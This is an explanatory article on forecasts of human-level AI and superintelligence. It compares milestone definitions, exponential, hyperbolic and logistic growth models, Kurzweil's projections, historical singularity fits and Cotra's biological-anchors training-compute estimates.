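# Forecasts of Human-Level and Superhuman AI: Exponential Projections and Cautious Technical Models

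## What the forecasts predict and the growth curves they use

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do people's intellectual work, and how quickly they would then surpass people. As of late 2026, the estimates differ by more than twenty years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can take over AI research from the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year when a commercial AI system will beat strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming this happens before 2100.

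Both groups forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something similar, will arrive. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a person. To predict a date, forecasters have to turn that definition into a test, and their tests differ a great deal. They also extend different growth curves, and curves that look alike for years can later diverge widely.

### The milestones

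The narrowest milestone in common use is automated coding, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast, calls the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of whether a company depends more on AI than on its engineers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as reporting in November 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. A company in that position may still need engineers to decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong, and if forced to choose it would keep them and give up the AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) collects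 other Anthropic figures that support this. AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, but in August it completed only 26% of research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision.

Research also takes judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what their results mean. The AI Futures Project calls this judgement "research taste", and its next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), requires it. Lifland and colleagues place the SAR roughly where a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An SAR could still be worse than people at law or accountancy.

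A wider target is AI that can do every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls its version Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's overlapping definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A TED-AI would not meet this definition if it wasn't for sale or cost too much to run.

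Some AGI tests are lax in one respect and strict in another. A much-cited AGI question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the robotics could make the test harder than doing remote jobs, but the question doesn't test long projects or new scientific insight, so an AI might pass it and still be unable to do most remote work.

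For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2116.

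The two forecasts are 69 years apart, although the events look nearly identical, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. It may be an effect of framing, since the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Slow adoption shouldn't explain it, because both definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The actual automation of every occupation would therefore come later than either milestone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI research, which it counts as automatable once AI can make equivalent technological improvements at equal cost, even if regulation or slow diffusion (the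 spread of a technology into actual use) keeps people in their jobs afterwards.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as exceeding the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Two forecasters could both expect a SAR in December 2027, AI that matches experts at every cognitive task in 2029, capable robots in 2036 and most occupations actually automated by 2055. One might still say that "AGI" or "transformative AI" arrives in 2029 and the other that it arrives in 2055, depending on which milestone they mean. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, lists several more dates that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first large impact on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.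 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared ten earlier forecasts with medians from 2039 to beyond the year 3000, and warned readers that the forecasts covered slightly different things.

### What goes into AI progress

Most of the forecasts are based on an explanation of what makes AI better. During a training run, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its performance on a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP. More training compute generally produces a more capable model.

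Better methods produce a more capable model from the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. As one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026 that had fallen by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

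Effective compute is the amount of compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, then trains another with 4 × 10²⁶, using methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute has risen by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so the second model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If the company could no longer afford bigger runs, it would still keep the threefold gain from better methods. Forecasters like this measure because it combines two trends into one and lets them attach a threshold to a milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, describes using measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The single number hides the fact that a method that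 saves two thirds of the compute in a small run may save more or less in a large one, and that lower prediction error may not make a model better at useful work.

A shortage of good training data could hold back capabilities even with plenty of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides of this question, including an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

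Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and AI companies often use a large part of their compute for these. They also use compute for inference, which means running finished models, and some of that now goes to AI agents that do research. More capable AI therefore helps to find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. The strength of this feedback depends on how far extra researchers can make up for limited compute. If an idea has little value until researchers test it on thousands of chips, a company that multiplies its AI researchers by a hundred will mostly have more experiments waiting for chips. The increase would help far more if clever researchers could get by with small experiments.

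### Putting capability on a scale

Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) don't last long enough to provide the data for a growth curve, because models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Comparing the results of models that took several of the same tests shows how hard each test is relative to the others.

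The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on one with a slope of 0.08 and 72% on one with a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index uses only benchmark scores, so it measures how well models do on the kinds of tasks benchmarks test and does not directly measure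 how much useful work they do.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. This matters for arguments about exponential growth, because plotting the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity gives a straight line. Two people who report "linear" and "exponential" improvement in AI may therefore be describing the same models on different axes. A single axis also poorly represents tests that are trivial for people but hard for AI, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, which makes it awkward to mark "human level" on it.

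### Three curves from one starting point

Call the quantity of interest *x*, whether that is effective compute, task length or something else. Three equations cover most of the forecasts:

$$\text{Exponential:}\quad \frac{dx}{dt} = kx$$

$$\text{Hyperbolic:}\quad \frac{dx}{dt} = kx^{r}, \quad r > 1$$

$$\text{Logistic:}\quad \frac{dx}{dt} = kx\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

Under exponential growth, the rate of increase stays proportional to *x*, so the doubling time is constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises more than proportionally with *x*, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Logistic growth, the standard S-curve or sigmoid, starts exponentially and then flattens as *x* nears a ceiling *L*.

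In this comparison, all three curves start at *x* = 1 with a growth rate of 0.7 a year. The hyperbolic curve has an exponent of 1.5, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 64 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 33 | – | 25 |
| 10 | 1,097 | – | 92 |

The hyperbolic column stops because that curve reaches infinity after about 2.9 years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. The first doubling takes 0.84 years, the second 0.59 and the third 0.42, and infinitely many doublings that keep getting shorter at this rate take a finite total time.

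Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can be faster than exponential without any singularity. If *x* increases at a rate of *x* log *x*, it grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord is also not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. A hyperbola can describe a period of very fast growth well and then fail, much as an exponential describes the early growth of an animal population until food runs short.

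The exponential and logistic curves agree to within about 1% after one year and are 3% apart after two, which is less than the error in any measure of AI capability. The hyperbola separates sooner, but only because its exponent is 1.5. With an exponent of 1.1, it reaches 2.1 after one year and 4.5 after two, which is hard to tell from an exponential in noisy data. It still reaches infinity after 14 years.

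The ceiling of an S-curve is especially hard to estimate from early data. In the example, raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes the value after two years only from 3.9 to 4.0. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but little information about the ceiling or the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. The paper constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect data from the exponential part would not be enough to determine the ceiling.

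Sandberg and colleagues also give discouraging practical examples. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues find that curves fitted too early typically put the inflection point close to the present.

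*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR had gathered the data and fitted an exponential to it. The S-curve matches the past data more closely and predicts a plateau in the near future, while METR's curve keeps rising. The paper concedes that the comparison isn't rigorous because its model has more adjustable parameters. An S-curve fitted too early is also likely to predict a slowdown about now, whether or not one is coming. The exponential's fit to past data isn't good evidence that growth will continue either, since early data can fit both curves.

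A forecast needs to explain why a growth curve should continue or bend, as well as fit past data. The AI Futures Project gives reasons for bends in both directions. Growth in compute and labour could slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy, while AI that speeds up AI research would accelerate the trend. Researchers can test these explanations before the forecast date, which they can't do with a fitted curve alone. If progress comes mainly from compute, it should slow when spending on chips levels off, whereas doubling times should keep getting shorter even then if AI-driven research is the main cause.

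## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and other projections of a singularity

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has the best-known explanation of why growth might continue after a technology reaches its limits. He accepts that progress in every technology follows an S-curve and eventually flattens, but he thinks a new technology then takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. On this basis, he has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity", a break in human history caused by extremely fast technological change, in 2045.

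### A chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) measured progress by how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. He plotted 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

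On Kurzweil's logarithmic chart, the line through the machines curved upwards, which meant that computing power per dollar was growing faster than exponentially. He estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

He explains this with a feedback loop. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount people spend on computing. *V* is proportional to *W*, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, *N* × *V*. If spending is constant, *W* grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then

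$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k\,e^{gt}\,W, \qquad W = W_0\,\exp\!\left[\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right]$$

This is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil's printed solution is slightly wrong because it simplifies to an exponential of *t*², but the curve he fits to his data is a true double exponential.) Such a curve never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a mathematical one. He writes that growth will merely look infinite to people with today's minds.

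The loop assumes that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however advanced the computers already are. If improvements get harder to find, growth will be slower. The argument also depends on a new technology being ready each time an old one reaches its limits, and the evidence for that is four past changeovers.

### From $1,000 of computing to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y* is

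$$C(y) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100}\; -\; 11}$$

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. His curve reaches this capacity in 2023 and that of ten billion brains, 2 × 10²⁶, in 2049.

The dates are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the brain estimate. On Kurzweil's curve, as he argues, even large errors in that estimate shift the dates by relatively few years. The table starts from the curve's value for 2000 and shows when $1,000 would buy each amount of computing if acceleration continued, if the doubling time stayed at the curve's 2000 value of 1.2 years, or if it went back to two years. The middle row uses a higher estimate of the brain's capacity, which Kurzweil (2005) gives in *The Singularity Is Near* for simulating every detail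 of its neurons.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (one brain) | 2023 | 2027 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁹ (one brain, higher estimate) | 2031 | 2038 | 2063 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ (ten billion brains) | 2049 | 2067 | 2112 |

Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's projection. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, or nearly 7 × 10¹⁴ in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. Per $1,000, that is between 1/400 and 1/50 of the calculations per second that Kurzweil estimated for one brain.

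The 2045 date comes from the 2005 book, which lowers the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. He doesn't think this is a big enough change to be the singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he dates the singularity to 2045.

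AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that the argument doesn't explain why a billionfold advantage would bring a profound transformation when equality would not. The arithmetic is also weak, because going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between 2032 and 2045 would require computing per dollar to double every five months. The fastest doubling time Kurzweil found in the historical data was about a year. He suggests that specialised chips and spare capacity on the internet might raise the early-2030s figure to 10²⁰, but computing per dollar would still have to double every eight months.

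### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI also depends on software, which these hardware calculations don't cover. In his projection, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2023, which leaves six years to develop the software. He calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. Better scanners, eventually including blood-cell-sized robots travelling through the brain's capillaries, would record how its circuits work, and engineers would copy them.

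AI Impacts reconstructs Kurzweil's reasons for thinking the software would be ready in time. The resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data were both doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data. But the argument includes no estimate of how much data or modelling it would take to reproduce human intelligence. Without one, yearly doublings can't give a date, so Kurzweil in effect assumes that the software will be ready soon after the hardware.

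Kurzweil describes a simulation of the cerebellum, a brain region that helps coordinate movement. The simulation had just over 10,000 neurons and learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, much as people and animals do. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, so by his figures the simulation was about one five-millionth of full size. He thought expanding it would not be difficult because the same wiring pattern repeats billions of times.

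Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this part of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011). They agreed that computers would keep getting faster, but argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of thought, and that this understanding doesn't grow exponentially. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they usually find more complications and need more specialised theories to explain them. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would be especially strong for the brain, where evolution had shaped each structure for its own purpose.

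Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which describe the brain. He attributed most of the brain's apparent complexity to repeated patterns and learning.

The reply puts a limit on the size of the design but doesn't show how long it would take to find. Even a simple design can be hard to discover, and biologists may need decades to learn how a genome builds a brain. Developers made the language models of the 2020s without that knowledge, by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text rather than copying brain scans. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience wouldn't produce the software on Kurzweil's schedule, but wrong to treat an understanding of human thought as a requirement for capable AI. Kurzweil was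 closer to the truth about how simple the design could be, since the code that defines and trains a neural network is short compared with what the network learns.

### Dates from trends in hardware and world history

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already made a forecast based on hardware progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on the steady improvement of computers over the previous few decades and did not estimate the brain's capacity. He expected progress to become much faster once such an intelligence was in charge of research.

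Other researchers have looked for an approaching singularity in the history of the human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed the opposite for people, who can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population becomes better at overcoming natural limits. Its growth rate then rises with its size, which gives the hyperbolic equation with an exponent of about 2. Their fit was

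$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until then.

The curve fit the data closely, with a typical error of about 7%, and von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the population estimates of his time to predict the date to within 30 years. The curve also did well for decades after publication. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the date. By the start of 2025, the population had fallen far behind, at a little over 8 billion compared with the formula's 96 billion.

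The population projection failed because people stopped having larger families as they grew more prosperous. The loop behind the growth had three steps: more people produced better technology, better technology could support more people, and people then had enough surviving children to use the extra capacity. The last step had held well enough for two thousand years that there was no sign in the data that it would end. But IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half of the 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended halving the birth rate to stop the growth, though they had expected this to require deliberate control. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations now projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s.

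The 5.5-year margin of error covered only the uncertainty in fitting this curve and assumed that the loop would keep working. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could restart acceleration by a different route. The old loop needed more people to get more researchers, whereas AI researchers could be bought directly with money.

Economic output gives a longer record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and each period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the one before. If another change of the same size followed, an economy that doubles every fifteen years would double about every 55 days. Hanson suggested this might happen within a century.

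His evidence is only two transitions, and he says it "weakly suggests" a third. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an earlier version of the same idea, put the next transition within about 50 years and the new doubling time between one month and four years. AI could cause such a transition, but the curve would look the same with any other cause.

The economist David Roodman treated growth as continuous acceleration in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His model of world output resembles von Foerster's population equation but adds random shocks at every moment, so it produces a range of possible histories rather than a single curve. A shock can speed up or delay later growth, because the growth rate depends on the current level of output. When the model is fitted to twelve thousand years of data, its median date for infinite output is 2047.

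Roodman didn't take the infinity literally, and his model fits the recent past badly. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but says we can't be sure this one will. A forecast of 2047 from his model therefore depends on something restarting the acceleration, and we can't tell from the long history of output whether AI will do it.

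### Looking for a bend or an acceleration

In "Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change" (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis used history to argue that change would soon slow. He gathered thirteen lists of major turning points since the Big Bang, such as the first life and the invention of agriculture, and treated shorter gaps between them as faster growth in complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic one, on which the rate of change had already peaked.

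Modis's evidence has two problems. First, people choose which events count as turning points and remember recent ones in more detail, which can make change appear to accelerate. This also weakens Kurzweil's use of similar lists. Second, Sandberg and colleagues' findings on S-curves fitted too early suggest that a fit made in 2002 would show a peak around 2000.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy instead. "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", first released in 2015, examines how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they are easy substitutes, firms will replace workers with them as computing gets cheaper, more of the economy's income will go to capital, and growth will accelerate. If computing is mainly useful alongside people, the shortage of people will hold growth back however cheap computing becomes.

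The same question arises for consumers. Suppose computing makes up 5% of spending and its price falls 20% a year. That adds roughly 1 percentage point to annual growth in real output. If people buy just enough extra computing to keep its share at 5%, it will add the same amount each year. Growth will accelerate only if the share rises. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, also points to the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. He first raised the issue in a 2005 review of Kurzweil, which he reposted because he thinks it already covered nearly all the claims in the current debate.

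Nordhaus checked for several signs of an approaching singularity, mostly in US data. Capital's share of income had risen, as the singularity hypothesis predicts, but slowly, and productivity growth had not accelerated. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate large language models, so they can't show how these models will affect growth. The tests are still useful because, unlike Kurzweil's main series, they distinguish faster computers from faster economic growth. But they may give little warning if AI has only a small effect on the economy until it can do nearly all of a job.

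### Kurzweil's record and the 2029 date

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his success rate. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reports his claim that 86% of 147 predictions made since the 1990s were right. Kurzweil graded them himself in a 2010 review of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he counted those that were "essentially" correct as correct.

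Independent graders were harsher. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on fitting S-curves, asked volunteers to judge the predictions in the same book. They rated about half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true. In 2020 he had volunteers judge the predictions for 2019, and they rated more than half as plainly false. The volunteers still had to interpret vague wording, but their own reputations didn't depend on the results.

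Some of Kurzweil's predictions missed their dates. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. He also expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010. The fastest machine in late 2010 reached about an eighth of that estimate, and supercomputers passed it in 2013, so the forecast was only about three years early. This fits the assessment in *Halfway to the Singularity*, which credits him with a good sense of the direction of technology but finds him weaker on how readily people will adopt it.

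Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both his 2029 and 2045 dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, but how they compare with other people's forecasts has changed. He recalls in RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) that after he announced the 2029 date in 1999, about a thousand people discussed it at a Stanford conference and estimated that human-level AI would take a hundred years. As of late 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that can take over AI research is two years earlier than his 2029 date, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI about two decades after it.

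Whether Kurzweil is right will depend on the test. He has publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who chat with it by text can't reliably tell it from a person. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a character. The bet is more demanding because its interviews last two hours, but it looks winnable for Kurzweil.

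Kurzweil has also made a much stronger prediction for 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing, and would require robots as well as software. This is much less likely by then, given that most of Anthropic's own research and development still needed closer human involvement in August 2026.

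Even if Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 comes true, it will be weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns, because computing per dollar has fallen short of his projection and the software has come from a source he didn't expect. Developers made up for much of the shortfall by spending far more than $1,000, training single models on tens of thousands of chips.

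## Forecasts from training compute and the brain

Kurzweil estimated when $1,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computing it would take to train a highly capable AI, and when a company could afford that much. Her median date for "transformative AI" (TAI) was about 2050 (Cotra 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*). Epoch AI's guide to the report describes TAI as a model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

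### Six estimates from biology

Cotra first had to estimate how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates from it, which she called biological anchors.

The lowest estimate assumes that training an AI takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. Cotra thought this was far too low for AI. It is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, and AlphaStar had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some knowledge from evolution, such as a basic grasp of faces and physical objects. She therefore multiplied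 the estimate by about a thousand.

The highest estimate counts all the computation performed by animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. She thought developers would probably need less computation, because natural populations are larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy test of ability.

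Cotra gave the most weight to three estimates that combine the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. *P* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The last term, *KP*^α, is the number of such stretches the model needs. Cotra took *K* and *α* from theory and from experiments with existing networks, which suggested that the data needed grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters (*α* is about 0.8).

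She set *F* at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. If the model needs one stretch of experience per parameter and each stretch lasts 32 subjective seconds, the training run takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP.

The horizon could be much longer. A model that predicts the next word can be scored immediately, but one learning how to pick up a new profession might need months of experience before anyone could tell whether it had improved. Cotra considered anything from one second to 32 years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She classed horizons of up to about 17 minutes as short, up to 12 days as medium and up to 32 years as long.

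The remaining estimate keeps the long horizon but replaces the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, because evolution selected among compact genomes that produce large brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly learn to do the same. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so by the same reasoning it should have cost only about $2 million to train a model that learns new video games as people do, but nobody had done it.

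Finally, Cotra ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements between that and 10²⁷ FLOP. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have paid for it and profited enormously.

### From compute to dates

In 2020, AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million. At that price, the short-horizon run of 10³² FLOP would have cost $10¹⁵, more than ten times the world's annual economic output.

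Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the most expensive training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

If better algorithms also halve the compute requirement every two and a half years, it falls about 120-fold by 2037, to roughly 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A dollar then buys 120 times as much compute as in 2020, so the training run costs about $70 billion. By then, spending has doubled six times since 2025, to about the same amount, so a company can afford the run.

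The table does the same calculation for the median of each anchor, with US GDP growing 3% a year. It leaves out the limits that Cotra placed on how far prices and algorithms could improve. The weights are her probabilities that each anchor is the right one. (Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
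| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 2037 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2054 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra left a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. In her full model, each anchor is a wide probability distribution, and she combined them using these weights. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that falls within the training compute a company could afford by then. It came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

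### Is the brain a useful guide?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" (2021). In his view, brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about what one needs from what the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did, though he offered few numbers.

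Cotra's link between brains and machines rests on thin evidence. She relied partly on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, comparing human technologies with their counterparts in nature. He found that the technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. It isn't clear why neural networks should fall in the same range.

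Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method is still useful for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, so if it becomes affordable by some year, researchers might succeed sooner with a cleverer method. This argument holds only if a big enough version of known methods would work. Cotra thought that her model gave too high a probability of transformative AI by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it gave too low a probability by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

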